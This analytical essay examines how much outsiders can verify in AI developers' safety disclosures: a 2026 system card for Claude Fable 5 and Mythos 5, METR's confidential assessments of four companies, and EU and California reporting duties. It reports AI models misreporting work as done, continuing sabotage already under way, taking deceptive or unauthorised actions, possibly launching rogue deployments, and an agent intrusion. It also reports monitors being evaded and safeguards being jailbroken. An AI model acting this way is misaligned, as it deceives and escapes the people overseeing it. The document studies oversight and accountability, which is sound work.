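Scores for many developers show which subjects their documents cover, but reveal little about the evidence behind a single result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is about 320 pages long, but outsiders can check little of what it contains.

The two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for topics such as hacking and biology. When a classifier detects such a topic, it blocks the request or passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners can use it.

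### The contents of the card

| Part | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Opening pages and introduction | 14 | Corrections, summary, safeguards |
| Catastrophic risks | 42 | Weapons, automated AI research, misaligned actions |
| Cyberattacks | 13 | Hacking ability, attacks on the safeguards |
| Harmful requests | 17 | Child safety, self-harm, bias, elections |
| Agents | 11 | Misuse, hidden instructions from attackers |
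| Alignment | 119 | Deception, reckless actions, awareness of being tested |
| Model welfare | 34 | The model's apparent preferences and reactions |
| Capabilities | 56 | Coding, mathematics, professional work |
| Appendix | 13 | Interview results, blocked websites |

Alignment takes up more than a third of the card. It has no section on energy use, and its one paragraph on the workers who rate the model's answers gives no pay figures.

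The card leaves out some of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 is not close to replacing its researchers, mainly because staff used it every day before release and saw where it fell short. Claude searched the records of a sample of 886 uses for mistakes. It found 41 cases in which Mythos 5 had stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. The card prints five examples, but outsiders cannot read the other records or find out what Claude overlooked.

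Anthropic also relies on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own research. It has published some of these but withholds others "for competitive reasons". The withheld measures belong to N, the unpublished part of the evidence, although the card reports the conclusion Anthropic drew from them.

### Who ran the tests and who could repeat them

The table below sorts the 21 tests in the chapters on cyberattacks and harmful requests. Each numbered evaluation and each additional outside tester counts as one test. Anthropic did not produce this sorting, and another reader might classify some tests differently. The fourth column counts the tests for which the card gives both the number of prompts or attempts and the scoring method.

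| Tests | Number | Who ran them | Size and scoring given | Could an outsider repeat them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability, published benchmarks | 2 | Anthropic | 2 | Not on Mythos 5 |
| Hacking ability, Anthropic's own tests | 2 | Anthropic | 2 | No |
| Hacking ability and strength of safeguards | 2 | AISI | 0 | No |
| Attacks on safeguards by other outsiders | 5 | A bounty programme and four testers | 1 | No |
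| Attacks on safeguards by an automated attacker | 1 | Anthropic | 0 | No |
| Harmful and harmless requests, long conversations, child safety, self-harm, disordered eating | 6 | Anthropic | 0 | No |
| Elections | 1 | Anthropic | 1 | No |
| Political even-handedness | 1 | Anthropic | 1 | Yes |
| Social bias | 1 | Anthropic | 1 | Nearly |

Anthropic ran 14 of the 21 tests alone. The card gives the size and scoring for half of these, but for only one of the seven that involved outsiders. This is the opposite of the pattern in the study of social impacts, probably because a system card contains only excerpts or short summaries of what outside testers found.

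The test of political even-handedness is the only one an outsider could fully repeat, because Anthropic has released the questions and ran them on Fable 5 with its public settings. The questions on social bias are also public, but Anthropic ran them on Mythos 5. Fable 5 should give similar answers, since its extra safeguards are unrelated to these questions.

The two published hacking benchmarks are available to anyone, but Mythos 5 is not. Testing Fable 5 instead does not solve the problem, because its classifiers block some tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get, including refusals and answers from Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 answers 80 of 100 tasks and gets 72 right, and its classifiers block the other 20. Its score is 90% if the tester leaves out the blocked tasks, 72%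 if they count as failures, and 82% if Opus 4.8 takes them over and solves 10.

Such gaps are common in developers' reports. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, compared reports of tests that both a developer and an outsider had published. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the tests, and the developers gave none.

Readers can sometimes work out a missing number. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, with a margin of 14 percentage points. If that is an ordinary 95% margin m around a share p, the number of conversations is about

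n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

This gives about 49, a small number for such an important subject.

The sample leaves out the weapons tests, whose prompts Anthropic has good reason to withhold, but the card gives enough detail about them for some checks. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, using Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic calls this the strongest single sign that the model might replace the experts someone would need to develop a new weapon. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places in 4 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 20% of the time. The result could easily be luck, although Anthropic also considered several other tests.

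### Three results and where else they appear

ExploitBench, one of the published hacking benchmarks, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 steps, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Lee and Brumley described the benchmark in a preprint in May 2026, a month before the card. The score for the released model presumably appeared first in the card, so a count of papers would include the preprint but miss the score. Anthropic warns that its scores may not be comparable with those on public leaderboards, because it switched off all the safeguards.

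The second result is METR's assessment of whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research. METR gave a pre-release version 38 of its hardest software tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic. The card's summary says only that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, which is accurate but leaves out how tentative METR was. The card describes the quoted passage as an excerpt from METR's report, so at least Anthropic has a longer version.

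AISI's finding about safety research is harder to trace. The card's section on alignment risk refers to outside tests in which the model received a task record that already contained steps towards compromising the research, and the testers checked whether it continued. Mythos 5 did so more often than earlier models, but the section gives no figure and points to a later chapter for details. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, puts the increase at about seven times.

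The ratio does not show how common the behaviour is, since a rise from 1% to 7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. The test also measures only whether a model stops sabotage that is already under way, not whether it would start any. Anthropic does not consider the behaviour actively dangerous, because the testers had written the opening steps, and it had seen similar results with earlier models. This is a fair reason not to treat the figure as a rate of sabotage in ordinary use. But agents increasingly continue work that other agents began, so a model that does not stop could still cause harm.

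Simula takes the finding from the card and mentions no separate AISI report. AISI may have published one, since it had previously shared results from two of its hacking simulations. The card could not have included the final result of another AISI test, because AISI was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards against hacking when the model came out. Its testers had obtained answers to single harmful questions within hours, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not yet make it complete long tasks reliably. A database that relies only on the card will record this interim finding.

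### Simula's comparison with other cards

Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open and checkable the documents were rather than testing the models. At the time, according to Simula, a US export order had led Anthropic to shut down both models for every user, so outsiders could not have repeated even the open tests. Michael Riegler, who led the analysis, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, so the two criticisms of developers' reporting are not entirely independent.

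Simula concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal software or private evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings unavailable in its public interface. The results are not listed in the summary, but the full analysis is a separate entry in Simula's *CAISS reports*. The hacking tests fit the description, since Anthropic designed two of them and ran all four with the safeguards off.

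Simula's more serious criticism is that the card reports declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula's examples are AISI's finding about safety research, weaker resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), and poorer handling of self-harm.

The criticism is strongest for AISI's finding, which the card's executive summary does not mention. The summary instead describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models.

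It is weaker for self-harm, because the summary mentions some regressions. The share of appropriate responses in long conversations fell from 70% for the previous Mythos model to 54%, but the margins of error were 13 and 14 points, so a difference of up to about 19 points could be chance. Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found the newer model slightly weaker, which makes a real decline more likely. Fable 5 reached 96% with the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chatbot, but other companies that build on the model have to write their own.

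Simula and Anthropic seem to disagree about prompt injection. Anthropic reports the best result so far on an outside benchmark and calls the Mythos models its most resistant yet. But on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the previous Mythos model. Simula may be referring to those tests.

Simula rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination (when a model has seen test questions during training), but complains that Anthropic has stopped publishing some details about contamination. Simula also found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show declines in safety like those of Mythos 5, and it considers the problem industry-wide. Its summary includes no reply from Anthropic.

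### Two questions from a reporting standard

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) places it in the same tradition as model cards. STREAM focuses first on chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, reports should include the information a reader needs to judge a result, including what score would be a cause for concern and how the people in any human comparison were chosen and tested.

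The card meets the first of these two criteria for Mythos 5's result on VCT, a multiple-choice virology test that includes images. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. However, the three earlier models in the comparison scored between 0.47 and 0.57, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between recent models. Anthropic treats the result as one of several indicators.

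The card does not meet the second criterion on its own. The section gives the experts' average but not how many there were, how they were chosen or how long they had, and it refers readers to earlier cards for details of the test. Anthropic gives more detail for a test of designing RNA sequences. It reports that the comparison group was 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task.

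### How the documents change

Anthropic revised the card on 11 and 25 June, but the cover is still dated 9 June. Anthropic also hosts a second copy that has the same cover date and probably lacks the later corrections. Someone who cites "the system card of 9 June" could therefore mean any of three texts.

At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that made it less useful for building rival AI models. According to a quotation in a forum thread, *System Card*, the original card stated that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Simula criticised Anthropic for reducing the model's performance without telling users. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that an Opus model takes over, and had rewritten the card's description of it. The current card therefore describes a different safeguard from the one Simula criticised, though the list of changes mentions the replacement.

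On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the rest of the card. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then raised the assessment to "low", because recent incidents had made Anthropic less certain. Someone comparing the new summary with a copy of the June one from before the correction would miss this increase, because both say "low".

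Outside findings can change too. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after the cover date, partly because Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, had updated its report.

Sometimes the correction appears in a different document. The June card reports that a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI model had run on different types of processor, which affected the scores. Anthropic repeated it on one type. Of the eight older models with published scores, four rose by more than 30%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, there are now three figures:

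| Source of the figure | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Printed in the Sonnet 4.6 card by mistake | 16.53× |
| Calculated in the original analysis | 22.33× |
| Repeated test in June 2026 | 35.52× |

A database that collects every figure could count this one test of one model as three results. Checking other sources would rarely reveal the error. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database.

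Anthropic listed all of these changes, but companies often don't. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. He collected the public versions from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. He then checked whether each company's own account of the revision would tell a reader about each material change, such as a weaker obligation or a higher threshold. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that the account omits and P the number that it mentions without giving the direction or substance, then

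strict rate = (S + P) / M, and lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%, so companies explained about 36% of material changes, mentioned 34% only vaguely and left out 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows. No other person coded the rows independently. Zhu's review mostly moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowers the lenient rate but does not change the strict one.

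Zhu left out system cards, so his rates do not apply to them directly, but cards rely on the frameworks. When Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 does not cross its threshold for novel weapons, it means the threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, and a later version could give the same label a different meaning. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of recent revisions to that policy, so readers can see every change. But it has withdrawn three earlier versions of its other framework, so readers have to trust Anthropic's list of what changed in that one. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers replaced a file under the same address or version label without giving the new text its own identifier.

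The model behind a card can also change. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine use dated or numbered model names, and seven publish numerical safety results, but none of the nine publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety document. Only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general name currently means. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times.

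One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study measures what companies disclose, so it cannot show how often they change a model without telling anyone. But an outsider who repeats a test from a system card and gets a different score may be unable to tell whether the original result was wrong or the company has since changed the model.

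## METR's 2026 risk report: what four companies showed in private

Readers of a system card see only what the developer chose to publish. An outside tester who signs a confidentiality agreement can see more, but may not be free to publish it. METR examined four companies on such terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### How METR gathered the evidence

In a November progress report, METR (2025) proposed assessing each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combining the results into a public report on the industry. A test run for a product launch doesn't cover models that only the company's own staff use.

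Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). Each also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

METR then wrote private reports for the companies. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could publish, and they could have a fact removed or made anonymous. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits in response. Some of METR's earlier agreements had let a company approve the whole text, but the agreements for this report did not. According to METR's *Featured Research*,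 the report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, which is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' security measures. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

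### What became public, and in what form

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, summarises the evidence behind these findings. Outsiders could have collected some of it, for example from system cards or by testing public models. The table lists the evidence that depended on the companies' cooperation.

| Evidence from inside the companies | How the progress report presents it |
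|---|---|
| How staff use AI agents | One description for all the companies |
| Incidents in which agents misbehaved | A chart of incidents, which also includes cases from system cards and METR's own tests |
| Whether the best models can reason at length without writing it down | One answer for every company: no |
| Whether companies deliberately trained the written reasoning to look readable | One answer for all: they say they did not |
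| How well the companies monitor their agents | One verdict for all: monitoring caught many cases, but its quality varied |
| A METR researcher's test of the monitoring at Anthropic | Anthropic named |

Pooling loses no information when a fact is true of every company, as in the third row. That fact matters a great deal for safety, because people can only monitor reasoning that a model writes down, and outsiders would have trouble establishing it from a public product. But pooling hides differences between companies. For example, "variable quality" could mean that one company monitors its agents badly and three do it well, or that all four have some good systems and some poor ones.

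The last row is an exception because an Anthropic employee had started that project separately. The researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and got past its monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitoring had also covered the researcher's own notes. METR lists a March publication about this work, but first discussed some of the findings in the May report. Because of this project, readers know more about weaknesses at Anthropic than at the other three companies, which may have had similar ones.

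At least four private reports from this exercise remain unpublished, although the one public report draws on all of them. On its own initiative, METR also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

### What the redaction statement covers

In a one-sentence statement published with the report, METR said that none of the four companies had removed anything that mattered to its conclusions, apart from removals that the report itself points out. The statement does not list the exceptions, so readers have to look for them in the body of the report.

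This assurance is useful because readers could not otherwise rule out that a company had removed a fact that would overturn the conclusions. If METR judged correctly, the text includes a note about any such removal.

The statement does not specify how much the companies removed. METR acknowledges that the companies took out a number of interesting details supporting its key claims. It says it did not mark these removals because it did not consider them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls this a subjective judgement, and readers with other questions might judge differently. For example, the missing company names could be the most important redaction for someone who wants to know which of the four has the weakest monitoring.

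Nor does the statement cover anything that METR never saw. If a company did not mention an incident, it had nothing to redact.

The companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, METR could truthfully have included the same redaction statement in a report on the other four. Amazon has piloted risk assessments with METR, and xAI has given METR access to models, but neither is among the four companies in the report. They may have declined or left, or METR may never have invited them.

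METR's statement about a later report was much less reassuring. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026, presumably this one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The report also revealed, under codenames, three unreleased models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months and another from 2022.

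The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning: "Some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted." For example, Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers learned that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress but could not examine how it had reached that view.

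### Three reviews of Anthropic's own reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It argued that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible.

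| Report | What METR saw | What the public saw | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | The full text, an internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | The text with small, marked redactions; the checklist without answers | The model could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious |
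| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The full text, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | The text with five redactions | The model may recognise tests and behave differently in them, and there is little evidence on the limits of its abilities |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | An internal review, monitoring results, the questions of a staff survey | The text with no marked redactions, and summaries of the evidence | The evidence does not establish the conclusion |

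METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. Its disagreements were about how well Anthropic had shown this.

During the first review, Anthropic initially told METR in private that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such pressure can teach a model to leave out its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject in a system card.

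METR's access in the same review was limited. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, were the only redactions METR considered material to its assessment.

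METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the second report's redactions one by one. Anthropic had labelled four of the five as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have drawbacks for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with few drawbacks.

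Anthropic also gave METR private information beyond those five passages. It said that one of its experiments, on whether the model could carry out a hidden side task, had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. It also said that an automated scan of its training environments had failed on 4% of them, and that staff had done a basic check of the ones it missed. METR mentioned both facts in its review. The problems with the experiment made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put such facts in the report itself.

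METR's comments also changed the report. METR (2026) published one review of the 11 February draft and another of the revised 3 March text. The second review drops two significant and six minor objections. The final report makes a stronger argument than the draft METR first received, and its readers would have to compare the two reviews to find out what was wrong with that draft.

### The survey of 16 employees

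One disagreement concerns a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's March review stated that all five respondents had changed their answers after the follow-up. METR received more details for its review of the third report, and Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) therefore objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The correct result was 15 negative answers and one unknown. The error has little effect on the overall result, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence on this point, and METR had repeated the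 error itself before it saw the details.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises larger problems with the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at 1%. Staff were also told at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, which could have encouraged reassuring answers.

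From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of customer use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science.

The number of redactions in a report is a poor guide to how much evidence is missing, because a redaction marks only text that a company wrote and then removed. The third report had no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to assess, yet it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey answers that the public could not see.

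### Who could stop publication

The companies' power over METR's publications has varied, and the terms of the May Frontier Risk Report evidently did not become standard. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

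| METR's publication | The company's control | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the 2025 sabotage report | Review before publication | Nothing |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Review and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| Review of the section on automated research, May 2026 | Review and a general veto | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approval of non-public facts, but not of the report | Some details removed; METR gives no number |
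| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Review and approval | Nothing that METR considered problematic |

The right-hand column is reassuring, but a company's veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who knows about the veto may write a report that the company will accept. METR states that it did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol in response to OpenAI's review, and there is no evidence that it did. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

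### The case for confidentiality

Publishing details of a company's security and monitoring could help an attacker, but sharing them with an evaluator is also risky. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May, once trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR called both incidents near-misses. In a description of its precautions, METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's output. Security concerns are therefore also a reason to limit how many outsiders receive the evidence.

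Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold some evidence than other evidence. A rival could learn a lot from a description of how Anthropic trains its models, but probably much less from a survey's answer options. The conflict between disclosure and secrecy is hardest to avoid with evidence of how much AI is speeding up a company's research, because the best evidence is also what competitors most want. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave this reason for the November redactions, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

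The best argument for confidentiality is probably that companies would otherwise refuse to take part. METR could not force the four companies to cooperate, and they gave it more direct access to non-public information than companies had in its earlier evaluations. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, it might have received only what was already public. A report with gaps is better than no report, provided that readers know roughly where the gaps are.

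### The case for openness

Mistakes in confidential evidence can last longer because few people read it. METR needed a second review and more documents to find the missing survey answer, and nobody else outside Anthropic could have found it. METR also has a policy that staff should not comment on AI developers based on non-public information. This is a reasonable condition of access, but it keeps some of the best-informed outsiders out of public debate.

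METR also depends on the companies. It takes no payment for these assessments, but the companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research. METR writes that its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and made it less likely to object to redactions. A reader commented under the report's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR told its supporters that the report was the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks so far, which may be true, but it also states in the report that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

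Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which describe how much such an assessment can establish. The first is the best that existed in January 2026, when their paper came out. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in some important way only at the fourth.

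By these descriptions, the Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between the first two levels. METR looked at whole companies and tested their internal models itself, but it relied on the companies' accounts of how they had trained the models and which incidents had occurred.

A second outside group with the same access as METR could have reviewed the survey answers or the November bottleneck analysis without making either public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on a company's premises, and that a separate body should check the auditors' work. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but Mother Jones notes that companies still decide whether to grant such access while legal requirements for independent audits slowly take shape.

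## Reports that developers must send to regulators

METR could examine only what four companies agreed to show it, but regulators in the European Union and some American states can require reports by law. The public cannot read many of these reports. Partnership on AI says that new rules increasingly favour non-public disclosure. That describes the European rules well but California's only partly, because developers there must publish some documents and send others privately to the state.

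### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

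Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act, but can do so in another way. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting say they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

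California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### What developers must file and what they must publish

The table lists the main duties. The European rows come from the Code, and the California rows come from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the Office of Emergency Services is California's disaster agency.

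| Document | Recipient | When | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of approving it or an update | A summary, in some cases |
| EU: Model Report | AI Office | By the model's release; usually every six months for the most capable models | A summary, in some cases |
| EU: detailed records of tests and safeguards | AI Office | On request | Nothing |
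| EU: serious incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |
| California: safety framework (large developers) | The public | Review at least once a year | The text, with permitted redactions |
| California: transparency report | The public | Before the release of a new or substantially changed model | The text, with permitted redactions |
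| California: summary of risk from internal use (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
| California: critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing about individual reports |

The Model Report is the most detailed of these documents. It must contain every test result relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. System cards often contain much less, as the one for Mythos 5 does.

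Developers must give the AI Office the unredacted report, unless a national security law requires redactions. They can file up to 15 business days late, but only if they send an interim report straight away and the Office considers that they are acting in good faith. The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what the Office receives.

The public version can be far shorter. Under the Code, developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and developers can leave out sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. They do not have to publish one if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

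California's transparency report is public from the start. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, so large developers now have a legal reason to publish what AI companies used to publish voluntarily. They can redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

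The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone ask to see state agencies' documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports and developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally. Because this exemption limits public access to official records, the California Legislature had to add formal findings to justify it.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also provides for annual audits. An audit could be better evidence than a developer's account of itself, but it adds to the public evidence only if someone publishes the findings.

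### One test result in Europe and California

Suppose a large developer tests whether its new model will switch off the software that monitors it, and the model does so in 30 of 1,000 attempts. The developer's staff start using the model in March, and customers in Europe and California get it in June.

In March, the developer does not yet have to send the AI Office a Model Report, because that duty depends on placing the model on the market. The developer does have to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary might include the 3%, or only the developer's judgment that the risk is low.

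The full result reaches the AI Office by June, with a description of the test and at least five random samples. If the developer sends exactly five, the chance that at least one of them shows the model switching off the software is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

The random samples would therefore probably all look harmless. The Code partly solves this problem by requiring developers to add any examples that materially help to explain a risk, but the developers decide which examples those are.

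| Document | Would it contain the 3%? | Could a researcher read it? |
|---|---|---|
| California summary of risk from internal use | Possibly | No |
| EU Model Report | Yes | No |
| EU public summary | Possibly, but a general description is enough | Yes, if the developer has to publish one |
| California transparency report or system card | Probably in some form, unless the developer redacts it | Yes |

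A researcher is most likely to find the result in the system card. However, the card might describe the result only in words, such as "the model rarely interfered with monitoring", and such a summary might satisfy the law. European officials would then have read the exact figure, but it would remain unpublished.

If the company never released the model, it would have to write only one document in the table, the California summary. California's rule on internal use therefore covers a case that the European reports do not, but the public cannot see what the state receives.

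### What is known about the filings

Neither the Commission nor California seems to have published a count of the reports it has received or a summary of their contents. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027, but no similar report on developers' summaries of risk from internal use.

California's annual report could count very few incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk generally means something on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The National Law Review's list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, even if no one is injured. Many worrying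 incidents would still meet none of these criteria, so the report could count zero incidents in a year when some occurred.

At least one European filing is public knowledge. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face. This doesn't show how much OpenAI told the Commission.

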